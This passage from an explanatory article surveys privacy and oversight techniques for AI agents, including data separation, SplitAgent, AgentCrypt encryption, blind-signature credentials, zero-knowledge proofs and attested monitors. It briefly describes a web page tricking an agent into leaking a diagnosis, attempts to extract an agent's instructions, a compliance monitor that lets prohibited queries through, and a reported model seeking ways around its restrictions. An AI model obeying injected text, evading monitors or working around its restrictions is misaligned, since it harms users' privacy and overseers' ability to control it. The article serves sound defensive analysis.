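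Attestation also does not make an agent honest or careful. It can confirm that a hotel's agent is running the expected software, but not that the hotel has a free room. If a malicious web page tricks a protected agent into posting its user's diagnosis on a message board, the hardware will run that step like any other.

### Keeping data in separate places

Another approach is to send less data. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator and several agents that each control one kind of data, such as medical or financial records. These agents never contact each other. The coordinator queries only the agents it needs, and each one makes its answer less precise before sending it.

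In one example, a user asks for a high blood pressure treatment they can afford. The medical agent lists suitable treatments, and the financial agent might reply "up to €50 a month" instead of sending bank statements. The medical agent receives no information about the user's debts, and the diagnosis is never shared with the financial agent. The topology is still a star, but the coordinator receives far less information than an ordinary orchestrator would.

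Pesare and colleagues don't report any measurements. Vague answers protect little if the coordinator can keep asking questions. The halving method that found the price of beet contracts also works on a salary. Twelve yes-or-no answers about what someone can afford could place a salary known to be below €100,000 within a range of about €25. Separate data stores therefore need a limit on the number of questions, as differential privacy does.

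*SplitAgent* (Jianshu She, 2026) divides the work between a company and a cloud provider. An agent inside the company holds the documents and replaces sensitive details before a more capable model in the cloud sees them. In a contract, for instance, a firm's name becomes "COMPANY_A" and $150,000 becomes "AMOUNT_LARGE". The replacements depend on the task. A contract review needs the legal structure but not the names, while a code review needs working syntax but not the passwords.

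| Arrangement | Task accuracy | Privacy score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | 92.5% | 0% | 1.0 seconds |
| Everything inside the company | 69.2% | 100% | 3.8 seconds |
| Split, with fixed replacement rules | 73.2% | 79.7% | 1.3 seconds |
| SplitAgent | 83.8% | 90.1% | 1.5 seconds |

SplitAgent recovered more than half of the accuracy that the company would lose by keeping everything in-house. But the documents were synthetic, and the paper's figures don't always agree. The paper reports that adapting the replacements to the task made the results 24.1% more useful than the simplest fixed rules did, but its averages (0.912 and 0.612) imply a gain of 49%.

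SplitAgent can also add noise for differential privacy. Accuracy was 83.4% at ε = 0.5 and 78.2% at ε = 0.1. A sample message in the paper sets a total budget of 5, which would cover ten exchanges at 0.5. A job with 50 exchanges could use only 0.1 for each. Replacing names doesn't provide differential privacy by itself, and a contract with an unusual clause may identify the parties without naming them.

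Companies may want to keep their agents' methods private as well as their data. *Skill-as-API* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent offer a service to others while its code and instructions stay on its owner's machine. In a test, ten attempts to trick such an agent into revealing its instructions all failed, though ten is too few to show that the design is safe. The design doesn't hide users' data from the agent that provides the service.

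### Encrypting data before agents can leak it

All these designs depend on agents leaving out the right details, and AgentLeak found that agents often pass on details that nobody needs. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that agents will leak and tries to make the leaks unreadable. The system, developed at J.P. Morgan, has three levels.

At level 1, agents exchange plain text without protection. At level 2, every database entry has a rule about who may read it, and the tool that fetches an entry encrypts it for those people before any agent receives it. Suppose an HR agent should send Aron's salary to Alice, his manager, but confuses Aron with Aaron. Alice receives Aaron's salary in encrypted form and can't open it, because she isn't Aaron's manager. Agents that only pass the message along can't read it either.

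At level 3, agents can also compute with the data, but only someone allowed to see every input can read the result. This rule stops people from inferring private data indirectly. For example, Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She could ask for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see both salaries, but she could infer from the one she received whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary, software outside the language model encrypts it so Alice can't read it. Administrators can approve exceptions for particular calculations, such as an industry average.

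In 914 test scenarios, agents gave the right result about 84% of the time. They were right only 48% of the time when data had to pass through a chain of agents without going to the wrong one, and in none of the 12 scenarios based on real data thefts. Encryption prevented anyone from reading data without permission in every scenario, including those where agents gave the wrong result.

The perfect privacy score comes from the design rather than the agents' good behavior, and it applies only to correctly labeled data. The system stops if a label is missing, but a wrong label would presumably let the wrong person read the entry.

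Some parties can still see the data. At level 3, the agent that does the calculation normally works with unencrypted records. Fully homomorphic encryption can prevent this, but Karthikeyan and colleagues needed about 150 seconds to sort 50 encrypted numbers on a small cloud server. Whoever holds the system's master key can also create a key for any role and read everything, so the company that manages the keys becomes a new center.

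### Proving authorization without a name

A seller may need to know that an agent is authorized to buy, but not whom it represents. One option is to replace the user's name with a code. In Vaughan and Vaughan's prototype, a clinic computes the code from the patient's number and a secret key. But the same patient always gets the same code, so an insurer can link all of that patient's requests. Anonymous credentials can prevent this linking.

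The basic tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. Suppose a bank wants to vouch for its customers' agents without learning where the agents shop. In a toy version, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

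1. The agent picks the serial number 5 and disguises it by multiplying it by 8, which is 2 cubed. The result is 40, which leaves 7.
2. The bank confirms that the customer is in good standing, signs the 7 and returns 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on 5.
4. A shop cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so it knows that the bank signed this serial number.

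The bank has seen only 7 and 28. Even if the shop later shows the bank 5 and 14, the bank can't tell which customer they belong to, because the agent could have disguised the 5 with a different number. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the bank's secret.

Each credential works only once because shops reject used serial numbers. An issuer can also limit how many credentials each person gets. If Moltbook had required a credential for each account, it could have limited people to five agents each without learning their names, and about 17,000 people couldn't have registered 1.5 million agents. More advanced credentials let an agent prove a single fact, such as that its spending limit is at least €500.

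A credential can't hide what the rest of the transaction reveals. A delivery address identifies the buyer, and if the bank issued only one credential that morning, it can guess who used it. The issuer can also still refuse to give someone a credential. And if an agent misbehaves, the issuer doesn't know whose remaining credentials to cancel.

### Comparing the techniques

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | Use with free-form language |
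|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs, from the servers unless too many collude | Low for sums, 100 to 10,000 times the computation for complex work | Impractical for large models |
| Differential privacy | One person's effect on a statistic, from its readers | Less accurate results and a limit on questions | Poor |
| Trusted execution environment | Data in use, from the machine's owner | About 4% to 8% of speed on graphics processors | Good |
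| Separate data stores | Unneeded details, from the coordinator and other agents | Less precise answers | Good, if the summaries leave out the right things |
| SplitAgent | Names, amounts and similar details, from the cloud model | 8.7 points of accuracy and 45% more time than the cloud alone | Good, but unusual text can identify people |
| AgentCrypt, level 2 | Labeled data, from agents that relay it and people without permission | Labeling the data and managing the keys | Can carry text, but agents can't reason about it |
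| Anonymous credentials | The user's identity, from the seller and the issuer | Harder to cancel after misuse | Can't hide clues in what the agent writes |

The main difficulty is protecting free-form language. Secure multi-party computation and differential privacy have strong mathematical guarantees, but they work best on numbers. Karthikeyan and colleagues consider differential privacy for conversations an open problem, and cite an attack that succeeded almost half the time against one attempt to provide it. Trusted execution environments handle language well, but they depend on hardware whose protections researchers keep breaking.

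These techniques can be combined. An agent on the user's device could read the user's emails and settle on a bid of 7 credits. It would then send the hidden bid to three servers, along with a credential showing that it can pay. The language model has access to all the private data, but it runs on the user's device, and only the hidden bid and the credential are sent out.

This would work for auctions, votes and requests for machine time. It wouldn't help much with the sale of a used car, where the buyer's agent asks about rust and the seller's agent has to answer in words.

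### Catching misuse in hidden data

The most serious objection to these techniques is that hiding inputs also hides misuse. A marketplace operator that sees every hotel's prices can look for collusion, but it loses that ability if servers calculate prices from hidden bids. Someone who steals an anonymous credential is as anonymous as its rightful owner. Differential privacy makes it particularly hard to find one bad agent because it is designed to hide the effect of any one participant.

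Zero-knowledge proofs are one way to do this. They let somebody prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Her correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

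Cryptographers have used this idea to prove facts about hidden numbers. An agent could prove that its payment is within its user's limit, or that its bid is in the permitted range. Servers can also work together to check hidden inputs. Bogetoft and colleagues designed such a check for the beet auction but left it out because they thought the risk of cheating was too small to justify it. SplitAgent would use zero-knowledge proofs to show the cloud agent that the company's tools had run properly, but the paper doesn't measure how well this works.

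A proof can only show that an agent followed a precisely stated rule. Two hotels can collude and still prove that their prices are within the permitted range. The servers could test the hidden prices for suspicious patterns and reveal only whether they found one, but somebody would first have to define "suspicious". A rule for whether a message is manipulative is even harder to write. An agent can also prove that it processed a document correctly even if the document is forged.

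An attested monitor, a program that runs in a trusted execution environment, can handle language. It reads everything but reports only what looks like a violation. Agents can check which program is running before they send it anything. Omega, one of the systems that Forough and colleagues describe, already checks a written policy inside a protected area before an agent may use a tool.

Attestation identifies the monitor but doesn't show that its rules are fair. A program that looks for employees who mention a union can pass the same check as one that looks for fraud, so outsiders need to be able to read the rules. But Tomašev and colleagues advise keeping thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. A partial solution is to publish the kinds of behavior the monitor looks for and show the thresholds only to independent auditors.

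Monitors miss some violations and flag some harmless messages. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested a compliance agent that read and filtered requests. It blocked direct requests for someone else's records but let through questions about who had the highest or lowest score, even though its instructions prohibited them. False alarms expose innocent people by sending harmless messages to reviewers. If a monitor wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, a fleet that sent 2.7 million messages, as OpenAI's mathematics fleet did, would produce about 2,700 false alarms.

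Another safeguard is to split access to the records. The method that divided the farmers' bids among three servers can also divide a decryption key among five custodians, such as the deployer, a regulator, a court, an auditor and a users' association, so that any three can open a record together. No custodian can read the records alone, and the records stay readable even if two custodians lose their parts. If every job has its own key, opening one job's record doesn't open the others.

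Suppose an agent with an anonymous credential cheats 40 buyers. The buyers report the transactions, and three custodians agree to open those records, which contain the user's encrypted name. Everyone else stays anonymous. This works well when victims know that something went wrong. But the anonymity is conditional, because the custodians can identify anyone if three of them agree or a government forces three to cooperate. They may also start approving requests by reflex, as other human reviewers do.

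An auditor can detect some harms without identifying the people involved. For example, to find out whether a hiring agent rejects one group unfairly, an auditor could compare rejection rates computed from records the auditor can't see, with some noise added to protect individual applicants. But the auditor would probably have to read some applications to find out why the rates differ.

Harms that nobody expected are the hardest to catch. OpenAI's staff, for example, caught a model looking for ways around its restrictions only because they were monitoring it. Nobody could have asked for a proof ruling out behavior they hadn't thought of. An attested monitor might notice unusual behavior, but a person would still have to look at it to decide whether it was harmful.

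Custodians could open a small random sample of records to look for surprises. If they opened one in 1,000, they would have a 39% chance of inspecting at least one deal by an agent that made 500 fraudulent ones. They would also expose about one in 1,000 honest deals.
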